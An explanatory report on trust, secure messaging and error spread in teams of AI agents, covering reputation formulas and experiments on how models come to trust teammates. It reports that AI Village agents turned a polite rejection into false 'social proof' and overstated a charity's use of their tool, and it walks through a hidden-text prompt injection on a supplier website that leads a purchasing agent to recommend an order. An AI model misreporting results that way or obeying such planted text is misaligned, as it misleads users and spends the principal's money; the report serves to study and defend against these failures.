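# Trust, secure communication and the spread of errors and hostile intent among collaborating AI agents

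## What is a team of AI agents, and what has to be trusted in it?

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that divide a task and use one another's output. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code. One agent might search the web while another does the arithmetic and a third writes up the result. Companies build such teams because some jobs are too long for one model to keep track of, and because agents can work on separate parts at the same time.

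In this arrangement, each agent relies on work that it did not do and usually cannot see. If the searching agent misreads a price, the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct and the prose is clear. Outsiders can also exploit this reliance by planting text where an agent will read it or by changing a message on its way. Cryptography can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the message is true or that the sender meant well. A team therefore also needs a way to judge and check what its members produce.

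### What an agent has in front of it

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as running a search or opening a file, and the results back into text.

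The model inside the loop keeps no running memory. At each step it works from its context, which is all the text it is given before it writes its next output. One example is the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research initiative AI Digest. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent there starts each session with a prompt that covers its identity, the Village, its tools, its current goal, recent chat, its memory file and some of its recent activity on its computer. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. A line such as "I verified before reporting" can remain after the doubts and reasoning behind it have been lost. The agent therefore reads about its own past as text, much as it reads a message from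 another agent.

Agent A's output reaches agent B as text. The harness copies what A wrote into a file, a message or the result of a tool call, and B's harness pastes it into B's context, usually under a label with A's name. The message might use Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for messages between agents, and the tool call might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. B then writes its next output from everything in its context. B does not see the pages A read, the searches that failed or the points on which A's sources disagreed, unless A wrote them down. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the receiving agent typically takes a flawed input as a valid premise for its own work.

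An agent trusts another when it relies on that agent's output or request without checking it, in a situation where an error would do harm. The alternative is to verify the work independently, but this reduces the effort saved by working as a team. An agent that repeats all the other agents' work saves no effort compared with doing the job alone.

### Who receives whose output

A team's topology is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, everything passes through one hub, and in a mesh, every agent can write to every other. A chain or a star of *n* agents needs *n* − 1 connections, while a mesh needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That is 3 versus 6 connections for four agents, and 999 versus 499,500 for a thousand. Real systems often mix these patterns, for instance by grouping agents into sub-teams.

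The hub of a star is usually an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such team. The lead agent analyses the user's question and saves its plan outside its context, because the system cuts the context off beyond 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). It then creates subagents, each with a separate context, which search at the same time and return their findings. If the lead agent decides it needs more, it creates more subagents. Once it has enough, it passes everything to an agent that matches claims to sources.

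The engineers found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A team of Claude 4 models still beat a single model by 90.2% on an internal research test, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Both figures are from 2025, and several newer generations have since replaced those models.

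Anthropic uses a similar division in Claude Code, its coding agent. Each subagent has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary to the main agent. This saves room in the main agent's context, but the summary leaves out much of the evidence the main agent would need to notice a mistake.

Agents can also share a memory, meaning a file, database or message board that all of them can read and write. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a 1,000-agent team that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One lead and 999 helpers claimed tasks and shared notes in a single database. A shared memory changes the topology because agents that never message each other can still read each other's notes, so a team that looks like a star on the diagram may behave more like a mesh. A note can also outlast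 any record of who wrote it and how much evidence supported it.

### How common such teams are

Surveys from 2026 mostly measure the use of agents rather than teams. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. A trade-press survey, reported in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), comes a little closer to measuring teams. The median enterprise in it runs three orchestration platforms at once, although having a platform for coordinating agents does not prove that a company runs a team on it. The same survey found that 21% of enterprises cannot halt runaway spending by agents in real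 time.

Some companies already use teams of AI agents, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". According to the paper, agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool that takes a defined request and returns a defined answer, but they struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

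Some products already bring together agents that belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart, and Slack channels where coding agents from different companies work alongside a whole human team. Ownership matters for trust because a firm that owns every agent in a team can inspect and stop all of them. Reid and colleagues (2026) point out that the firm can't do this once its agents deal with another organisation's.

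### A purchasing team

Take an invented firm that needs 200 laptops with a three-year warranty. Its purchasing manager gives the job to four agents:

- The researcher looks up suppliers' prices and terms on the web.
- The analyst works out what each offer would cost.
- The writer turns the analysis into a purchasing report.
- The orchestrator hands out these tasks, reads what comes back and may place an order, as long as the total stays below $180,000.

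Findings pass from the researcher to the analyst to the writer, and each of these agents also reports to the orchestrator. All four may well run on the same model. As Anthropic's researchers put it, agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (the software around the model) and the model itself.

Suppose first that the researcher makes an honest mistake. Supplier A offers laptops at $780 with a one-year warranty, but the researcher records the price as covering three years. Supplier B charges $850 with three years included. The analyst multiplies correctly, gets $156,000 for A and $170,000 for B, and recommends A as $14,000 cheaper. But a three-year warranty from A costs another $110 per laptop, so A's real total is $178,000, which is $8,000 more than B's. The writer then produces a well-written report that recommends the wrong supplier.

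Such mistakes happen in practice. Kozobarich describes how agents in the AI Village built a web tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents saved the reply to memory as "social proof" that the tool was useful, with a note to include it in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective users that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

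Now suppose that the researcher reads everything correctly, but supplier C's website contains a line of white text on a white background that tells AI purchasing assistants to record the supplier as pre-approved and order today. The researcher follows this instruction, and its summary to the orchestrator lists supplier C's price as $880, describes the supplier as pre-approved and recommends ordering today. The orchestrator sees only this recommendation from a fellow agent, not the website. The spending limit does not block the order, because 200 laptops at $880 cost $176,000, which is under the limit.

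In the last case, every agent does its job properly. The analyst recommends supplier B and sends the orchestrator B's bank account number. An intruder on the server that relays the team's messages replaces that number with a thief's. The orchestrator then orders the right laptops from the right supplier, but the payment goes to the thief.

### Why a web page can give orders

The hidden line on supplier C's website works because a language model has no firm boundary between information and instructions. Ordinary software can have one. When a shop's website looks up a customer in a database, a careful programmer makes it send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats whatever the customer types into the name field as a name. A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request, a web page and another agent's message as one long sequence of text, and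 it computes its next word from the whole sequence.

Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text from a web page. This training produces a tendency, often a strong one, but no separate software enforces it.

Sorting sentences into facts and instructions in advance would not solve the problem either, because a sentence can be both. "Orders must arrive by Friday" describes a supplier's terms but also pushes the reader to act. Much of an agent's usefulness also comes from acting on what it reads, as when a user asks it to install a program by following the manual.

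Prompt injection means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection is harder to prevent in a team. A lone agent could in principle treat everything from outside as information, but a subagent is supposed to follow the instructions in the orchestrator's messages. And once the researcher has repeated the hidden line in its summary, the line reaches the orchestrator from inside the team.

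### Identity, reliability and authority

Asking whether one agent can trust another can mean asking who sent a message (identity), whether the message is right (reliability), or whether the sender is allowed to make the request (authority). Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

The swapped account number is a failure of identity, because the orchestrator has a message under the analyst's name that the analyst did not write. A digital signature, a code that the sender computes with a secret key and that anyone can check, would expose the change. It would not catch the misread warranty or stop the order from supplier C, because the researcher really did send that claim and that summary.

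Identity can be hard to establish without such tools. Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026) set up live agents with lasting memory, email accounts, files and a command line. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes in good faith and sometimes as attackers. In one scenario, as Kozobarich summarises it, two agents rightly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. But they took their agreement as a second confirmation, even though both had relied on the same identity signal, which the attacker might have compromised, and a false signal would have misled them both.

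The misread warranty is a failure of reliability alone. The right agent sent the claim, and reporting prices was its job.

The order from supplier C is a question of authority, which belongs to particular requests rather than to an agent as a whole. The orchestrator may tell the researcher to look up a price. The researcher may report the price but may not declare a supplier approved, and text on a supplier's website has no authority to instruct the team. Even a genuine request from the right person can be wrong, for example if the manager types 2,000 laptops instead of 200.

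### Faulty and hostile agents

A faulty agent is wrong without any intent to harm, like the researcher that misread the warranty. A hostile agent works against the team, whether someone built it to do so or an attacker took it over. The researcher that obeyed the hidden line is hostile for as long as it follows that line, even though nobody changed its model or code and the intent belongs entirely to whoever wrote the website. When the intruder swaps the account number, no agent is faulty or hostile, and the weakness is in the channel between them.

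A faulty researcher and a hostile one can look the same to the orchestrator, since each sends a short, confident statement under a familiar name, but they call for different checks. A faulty agent makes mistakes where its model is weak. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises market trends flawlessly but cannot read graphs reliably, and tests on similar material have a fair chance of finding such a gap. A hostile agent can give many correct answers before giving a wrong one on an order that matters. Asking the researcher to look again might well catch the misread warranty, but it might do nothing about supplier C, because the hidden line would still be on the page.

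It is hard to say how much of the danger comes from each. In July 2025 Reid and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough, rather than from strategic deception. But they considered only teams under one organisation's control and set adversarial settings aside, so we can infer little from their judgement about suppliers who plant text or intruders who change messages. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) take a wider view in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They warn that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents, and note that for some risks the agents' incompetence or vulnerability matters more than their objectives. The researcher that read supplier C's website is an example, because it had no aim of its own against the firm but was vulnerable to anyone who could put text in front of it.

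## How can trust be calculated from a track record?

The orchestrator in the purchasing team cannot check every price the researcher sends, but it can keep a record of how often earlier prices were right. Long before language models, computer scientists found ways to turn such a record into a number, at first for small groups of cooperating programs and later for online auctions and file-sharing networks. An operator can use the number to help choose between agents, decide whose work to verify, or set what an agent may do without asking.

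### From past experience to a decision

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) distinguishes an agent's general trust in another agent from its situational trust, which concerns one particular job. Someone may trust a brother to drive them to the airport without trusting him to fly the plane. Trust values range from −1 (complete distrust) up to, but not including, +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, in which the agent no longer considers the evidence.

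To decide whether to rely on another agent, an agent calculates two numbers:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust)

Utility is what the agent stands to gain from the job, and importance is how much the job matters to it. The agent cooperates if situational trust is above the threshold. It estimates general trust from its memory of similar jobs. In Marsh's model, an optimist takes the highest value it remembers, a pessimist takes the lowest, and a realist takes the average.

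Suppose the orchestrator has stored trust values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for the researcher. It rates the laptop job's utility at 0.8, its importance at 0.9, the risk at 0.6 and the researcher's competence at 0.8.

| Disposition | Estimated general trust | Situational trust | Threshold | Relies on the researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Realist | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.39 | Yes |
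| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.54 | No |

The same memories therefore lead to different decisions. Marsh acknowledged faults in the formulas. Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, an agent can have high situational trust in a partner it completely distrusts, for a job that would harm the agent. And if distrust outweighs competence, the threshold turns negative, which makes cooperation easier when it should be harder. Designers must also choose the inputs by judgement, since the method gives no rule for deciding whether a risk is 0.6 or 0.3.

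### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, started from something easier to observe, which is a count of good and bad outcomes. Their score is:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

To derive the formula, suppose the researcher gets each price right with some fixed but unknown probability *p*, and that before any evidence every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each right price multiplies the probability of the record by *p*, and each wrong one by 1 − *p*, so a record of *g* good and *b* bad outcomes has probability pᵍ(1 − p)ᵇ. The average of this probability over all values of *p* is *g*! *b*! / (*g* + *b* + 1)!, where *g*! means 1 × 2 × … × *g*.

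The chance that the next price is right is the average probability of the record with one more good outcome, divided by the average probability of the current record. This simplifies to (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2). The remaining uncertainty about *p* follows a beta distribution, which gives the system its name.

An agent with no record scores 1/2. After 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, in any order, it scores 9/12, or 0.75. But two recent failures seem more worrying than two early ones followed by good work, so Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of old outcomes at each step.

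With a factor of 0.9, the latest of ten outcomes counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, and the oldest as about 0.39. The ten weights add up to 6.51. If the two failures are the most recent outcomes, their weights total 1.90 and those of the successes total 4.61, so the score is 5.61/8.51, or about 0.66. If the failures are the oldest outcomes, their weights total 0.82 and the score is about 0.79.

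Forgetting also limits how high trust can rise. With a factor of 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 10, so even an endless run of successes gives a trust score of no more than 11/12, or about 0.92.

### Using other agents' opinions

An agent can also learn from dealings it took no part in. In the beta system, a central service adds up everyone's good and bad ratings but gives less weight to raters with weak reputations. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, one good rating from a rater with three good outcomes and no bad ones counts as half a rating. The same rating counts as 0.29 if the rater has three good and three bad outcomes, and as zero if the rater has no record.

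This raises the question of how far to trust the people who rated the raters. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, answered it for everyone at once. They were working on file-sharing networks, in which users' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another and some peers hand out fakes. The calculation has three steps:

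1. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, and counts any negative result as zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its opinions add up to 1. A dishonest peer therefore can't give its friends unlimited points.
3. The system gives every peer some starting trust, then recalculates each peer's trust as the sum of the opinions about it, each multiplied by the trust in the peer that holds it. It repeats this until the numbers stop changing.

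In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the trust scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. The final scores form an eigenvector of the table of opinions, meaning that another round leaves them unchanged.

On its own, this calculation can reward peers that collude. Suppose P and G are honest peers, while M and N work together. P trusts only G. G gives 90% of its trust to P and 10% to M, which once sent it a genuine file. M and N trust only each other. In every round, some trust passes from G to M and never comes back, so M and N eventually hold all of it. EigenTrust prevents this by sending a fixed share of trust back to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, in each round. If a fifth goes back to P, the shares settle at about 47% for P, 38% for G and 15% for M and N together.

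Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations. When 40% of peers colluded to spread fakes, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random, compared with around 10% under EigenTrust. Honest peers' mistakes alone made about 5% of downloads fake. The protection depends on the pre-trusted peers and fails if one of them joins the colluders.

### How to cheat a reputation system

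Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

The seller used the honest sales to build a reputation that made one large fraud possible. An agent can do the same by handling 99 small orders correctly and cheating on the hundredth, after which its beta score is still 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable transactions, which requires someone to record what each transaction was worth. This keeps an agent from building a reputation on trivial orders, but it can't reveal a fraud that hasn't happened yet. EigenTrust has a similar limit. In a simulation where 20 of 73 peers were malicious and sent genuine files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. Kamvar and colleagues also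 concede that EigenTrust does not deal with a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred requests. If one bad outcome could be disastrous, the order needs to be checked even when the agent has a good score.

A cheat can also escape a bad record by taking a new name. An agent with one good outcome and five bad ones has a beta score of 0.25, while a newcomer has 0.5. EigenTrust removes this advantage by giving both a score of zero, but this treats an honest newcomer like a known cheat. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this trade-off with game theory. It finds that cooperation can survive even when names are easy to replace, if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a reputation, and that no other stable arrangement does much better. The alternative is to make names hard to replace. Jøsang and Ismail assume that every agent has a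 verified identity and cannot change it.

In the EigenTrust simulations, always downloading from the most trusted peer would have made one peer the source of nearly every file. Peers instead chose sources in proportion to trust, and 10% of the time they chose a peer with a trust score of zero so that newcomers could earn trust. An attacker can exploit this with a Sybil attack, which means creating thousands of false identities at once. The attacker can fill the pool of untrusted peers with these identities, crowding out honest newcomers, and replace each one after it sends a fake file.

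The defence is to set a requirement for entry that an attacker can't easily meet. Kamvar and colleagues proposed a puzzle that computers could not solve, such as reading text in a picture. AI agents can now read such text, so the requirement would have to be something else, such as a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats.

Finally, raters can lie. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites research that found eBay ratings to be almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other also matched closely, which suggests that people returned favours and took revenge. Weighting opinions by trust helps only if those who deal honestly also rate honestly. Kamvar and colleagues tested the effect of dishonest ratings by adding spies that shared genuine files and then vouched for peers that spread fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, the group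 got other peers to download about 5,000 fakes, twice as many as when each malicious peer mixed real files with fakes. To catch such spies, a system needs evidence about the ratings themselves, which it could get by checking a sample of the transactions behind them.

*And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter, argues that trust models built to handle every attack have become impossible to understand without a PhD in mathematics.

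### When the agent behind the name changes

A track record is useful only if the person, firm or AI agent that earned it hasn't changed much since. People and firms usually change slowly enough for their records to stay useful. But an AI agent's operator can replace its model, software or context overnight without changing the agent's name.

Suppose an agent has 100 good outcomes and no bad ones, and its operator then switches to a model that fails every time. Without forgetting, the agent's beta score falls below 0.5 only at the 101st failure. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, this takes about seven failures, which may still be too many if each one is a laptop order. The record could restart whenever the model changes, but the operator would have to disclose the change, and an agent updated every month would always be a newcomer. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*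 (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents in open networks come and go, advertise abilities that others can't verify, and share no identity or reputation system.

Copying also makes ratings less reliable. An operator can create a thousand false identities from one model for little more than the cost of running the agents. Even when copies are honest, their ratings of one another are weak evidence. Jøsang and Ismail add ratings together on the assumption that they are independent, but copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, so a thousand of them may overlook the same misread warranty.

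Even an agent that has not changed can meet something new. The researcher might have read hundreds of supplier websites correctly before it reached supplier C's. Its record would be little help in predicting how it would respond to a hidden instruction, because none of the earlier sites contained one.

### Language models that keep score

Most research on negotiating language models has observed the trust that emerges between them without giving them a way to calculate it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TASMAN in which agents keep explicit scores of one another. The conditions were easier than those of an open market. Every party kept its name, so none could start afresh, and each agent scored the others from the public record of the game, so none could plant false ratings.

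In each game, five parties negotiated a project with five issues and four options for each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. Each party had private preferences and a minimum it would accept, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One party secretly wanted no deal. Every game had at least seven deals that met the minimums of all four honest parties, so they could pass a deal without the saboteur's vote. The same parties played 20 different games in a row and carried only their trust scores from one to the next. The researchers ran each series ten times.

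After each game, the agents scored one another in one of three ways:

- **Beta system:** the model counted good and bad conduct, such as keeping a commitment or raising a new objection once others had met the old one. Ordinary code then calculated the score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- **Rubric:** the model scored five set behaviours, including how often a party's vote sank a deal that one more yes would have passed.
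- **Free-form:** the model chose its own criteria.

The main results come from two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in more than 94% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

The agents were good at identifying the saboteur, meaning that they scored it lower than every honest party. In the main line-up, with two hard bargainers and two more flexible parties, they did this in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Free-form scoring was the best method for Gemini, at about 98%, but the worst for Grok, at 75% to 89%. The rubric worked well for Grok and poorly for Gemini. Only the beta system stayed above 89% for both. However, the beta system still gave the saboteur a score of 0.42 to 0.51, about what a stranger would get, because the agents reported little bad conduct.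 The saboteur stood out only because the honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. An operator who blocked every agent scoring below 0.4 would have let the saboteur through.

Trust scores alone did not significantly increase how often either model reached agreement, even though agents knew who the saboteur was. The researchers then told agents how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table shows Grok's agreement rates in a second line-up, with one hard bargainer and three flexible parties. Without trust scores, Grok reached a deal in 45.5% of these games.

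| Scoring method | Scores alone | The same scores, plus instructions | Instructions from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

With the scores held the same, instructions raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. This depended on the scores containing real information. With random scores, the same instructions gave 55.5% agreement, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 45.5%. Gemini scored the parties more accurately than Grok but gained less. Its largest gain was 16 points, in the second line-up, and it had no significant gain in the main one.

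Sarker and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' private reasoning. Many games failed narrowly, when a hard bargainer voted with the saboteur against a deal that met every honest party's minimum. In the main line-up, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's expected no vote made its own vote decisive. Some agents took the expected no vote as proof that the deal was already lost. Marsh's method calculates trust separately from the decision to cooperate, and these agents mostly went wrong in the decision.

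Instructions helped Grok's hard bargainers settle with the other agents and accept that the saboteur would keep blocking. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of the votes where its refusal prevented a deal, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

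## How do AI agents gain, lose and regain trust in one another?

Agents in most teams have no trust score to consult. The purchasing team's orchestrator would have only its context, perhaps including a few notes on earlier jobs, to decide whether to check the researcher's prices. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tests how models make this choice in a game where every check costs something and a missed error can be fatal.

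### The escape room

Four agents, A, B, C and D, must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent receives one arithmetic puzzle, and the answer to that puzzle is one part of the password. For the other three parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, every surviving agent chooses one of three moves:

- **Pass:** do nothing.
- **Verify:** pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. If the result differs from the answer on record, a rival answer joins the record.
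- **Volunteer:** submit a password, choosing between rival answers where there are any.

A correct password frees all the survivors, but a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins. Those that escape score one point per remaining coin, and the others score zero.

A, B and C run on the model under test. D is a script, and Chen decides in advance which games it will get wrong. Nobody tells the other agents when D makes a mistake, so they have to infer it from a conflicting answer to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

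Some models check far more than others, whatever their teammates do. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next. The normal version keeps a running summary of past games, so if it checks less than the memoryless version, something in that summary must have caused the difference.

Keeping the coin counts as trust because the agent then relies on a teammate's answer when an error could be fatal. The same model, with the same memory, checks more when D has a record of mistakes. An agent might also keep the coin because it has learned that checks are expensive or has become better at the puzzles, but neither reason explains this difference. The puzzles also change every game, so the agent can't be keeping the coin because it already knows D's answer.

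### How trust forms

Chen tested six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table shows how many checks A, B and C together made per game. The last column covers games after D failed once, in the first game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
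| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when D was always right. Their written reasoning was consistent with this. One Opus agent, for example, cited the "perfectly reliable coordination pattern" of games 3 to 10 as its reason to stop checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how often it checked. The drop for GPT-5.4-mini was in between, and Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether it was statistically significant.

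The agents learned that they could rely on the whole team, so the drop does not measure trust in D alone. GPT-5.1 had initially aimed only 7% of its checks at D, so most of the checks it stopped making were on other copies of itself. The same was true of the other three capable models, where checks on D account for less than a third of the drop.

The two small models might have overlooked the record, or read it without acting on it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second problem in even smaller models, with about three billion parameters. They trained each model to answer questions with the help of two other agents, one of which had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five. Then they swapped the two, so that the agent with the bad record gave the right answer. A model that relied on the record should have done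 much worse, but when the models could read the other agents' reasoning, their accuracy changed by only −5.4 to +2.7 percentage points, so they were mostly judging the arguments.

Ignoring the record helped in this test because the agent with the bad record was now right, but it would not help a model that cannot follow the arguments. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task in two. The model first reads only the history and writes a short assessment of each agent. It then answers the new question with that assessment, instead of the history, in its context. Even without training, this method raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points when the other agents showed their reasoning.

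### After a failure

In one version of the escape room, D was right for three games and then wrong in the next two. Opus went from 1.33 checks per game with a reliable D to 2.51, and Sonnet went from 2.20 to 2.87. Both still checked less than their versions without memory, so they had withdrawn only part of their trust.

A failure in the first game had a different effect, because the agents had no trust to withdraw yet. Over the ten reliable games that followed, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than their memoryless versions, but more than if D had never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it would have with an unfamiliar agent, despite D's later good work. Sonnet made 2.19 checks per game, almost the same as with a perfect D. That result is hard to reconcile with Chen's general conclusion that an early failure holds trust back.

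The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. For Opus and Sonnet, D's share stayed at about a quarter, and Chen concludes that these two recheck the whole team when one member fails. In a real team, that would burden agents that had done nothing wrong. But when D failed in each of the first two games, rather than just once, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%.

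Two failures far apart raised less suspicion than two in a row. When D failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 24% of its checks at D, no more than after a single failure, and Opus aimed 37%. A beta reputation score would not produce this pattern. Without forgetting, the score is the same in both cases. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, D's score after 11 games is 0.80 if it failed in games 1 and 2, but slightly lower, 0.79, if it failed in games 1 and 5, because the failure in game 5 is more recent.

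Chen's explanation is that the agents remember a verbal summary of a teammate instead of a count of its failures. An agent can easily summarise two failures in a row as "D is unreliable", and it then carries that phrase from game to game. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the way agents condense their memories. If it is right, an operator who fixes a faulty agent may also need to correct what its teammates have written about it. Otherwise, they might keep checking it long after the fault is fixed.

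### The cost of checking everything

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never came to trust its teammates, scored lowest in all six versions of the game, with 0.69 to 1.17 coins per agent. GPT-5.1, which checked least when D was reliable, scored highest in all six, from 3.80 coins when D never failed down to 2.60 when D failed three times in a row.

Across the versions in which D made mistakes, only 44% of Flash's agents survived, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered rather than from trusting a wrong answer. Among GPT-5.1's agents, 84% survived, and 32% of the deaths came from submitting a wrong password.

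Among the models in between, the ranking depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when D never failed, almost matching GPT-5.1, but fell to 1.92 when D failed twice in a row. Sonnet's score dropped less, from 3.08 to 2.71. A team's choice of model might therefore depend on how many faults it expects.

These results depend heavily on the game's rules. An agent dies whenever the team hesitates, so caution looks worse than it would in a job that could wait a day. If a wrong password had killed all four agents instead of one, GPT-5.1 might have lost its lead by deciding quickly. Each condition also had only 5 to 10 runs, the puzzles were one- and two-digit arithmetic, and D followed a script and could not respond to being checked. Newer models have since replaced the ones Chen tested. The study still gives good reason not to order agents to check everything, and a company could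 run a similar test before putting a new model in a team, since the method needs only ordinary access to the model.

### When a check is worth its price

Chen measured whether models checked less, but did not calculate how much checking would have been best. A simple rule gives a starting point. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

If an error would lose 20 units of value and a check uses 1, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1/20, or 5%. This assumes the check always finds the error in time. If it finds only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 10%.

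The orchestrator can estimate the chance of an error from an agent's track record. Under the beta formula, the estimate for an agent with no failures drops below 5% after 19 good outcomes, so the orchestrator could then stop checking jobs of this size. For the laptop order, the misread warranty would cost the firm $8,000. If a check costs $20, the threshold is 0.25%, and the researcher would need to get 399 prices right in a row before the check stopped being worthwhile. The orchestrator can therefore be right to trust an agent with a small order but check its work on a large one. Even so, a clean record does not protect against a hostile agent that is waiting for a large order.

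A check is also useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. Suppose supplier B's offer comes to $170,000 and the next best offer is $178,000. Checking whether B charges $850 or $860 per laptop is pointless, even if the researcher often gets such details wrong, because B would be cheaper either way.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models follow this logic. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an unreliable partner. Each scenario states the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

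In one scenario, a partner has a 70% chance of being good at a certain kind of job. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. If the partner succeeds at a first job, the chance that it is good rises to 87.5%. A software update may then change its ability, which lowers that chance to 72.5%. The partner therefore has a 26.5% chance of failing the final job. Failure would cost 12, so relying on the partner has an expected cost of 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.5, so the model should rely on the partner. If the first job had failed, the expected cost would be 5.88, and the backup would be the better choice.

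The next table covers all seven models. In 32 scenarios, the model could buy a test of its partner, but the test was not worth the price. In another 42, buying a test was the best choice.

| Model | All three decisions best | Bought a test not worth its price (of 32) | Skipped a test worth buying (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
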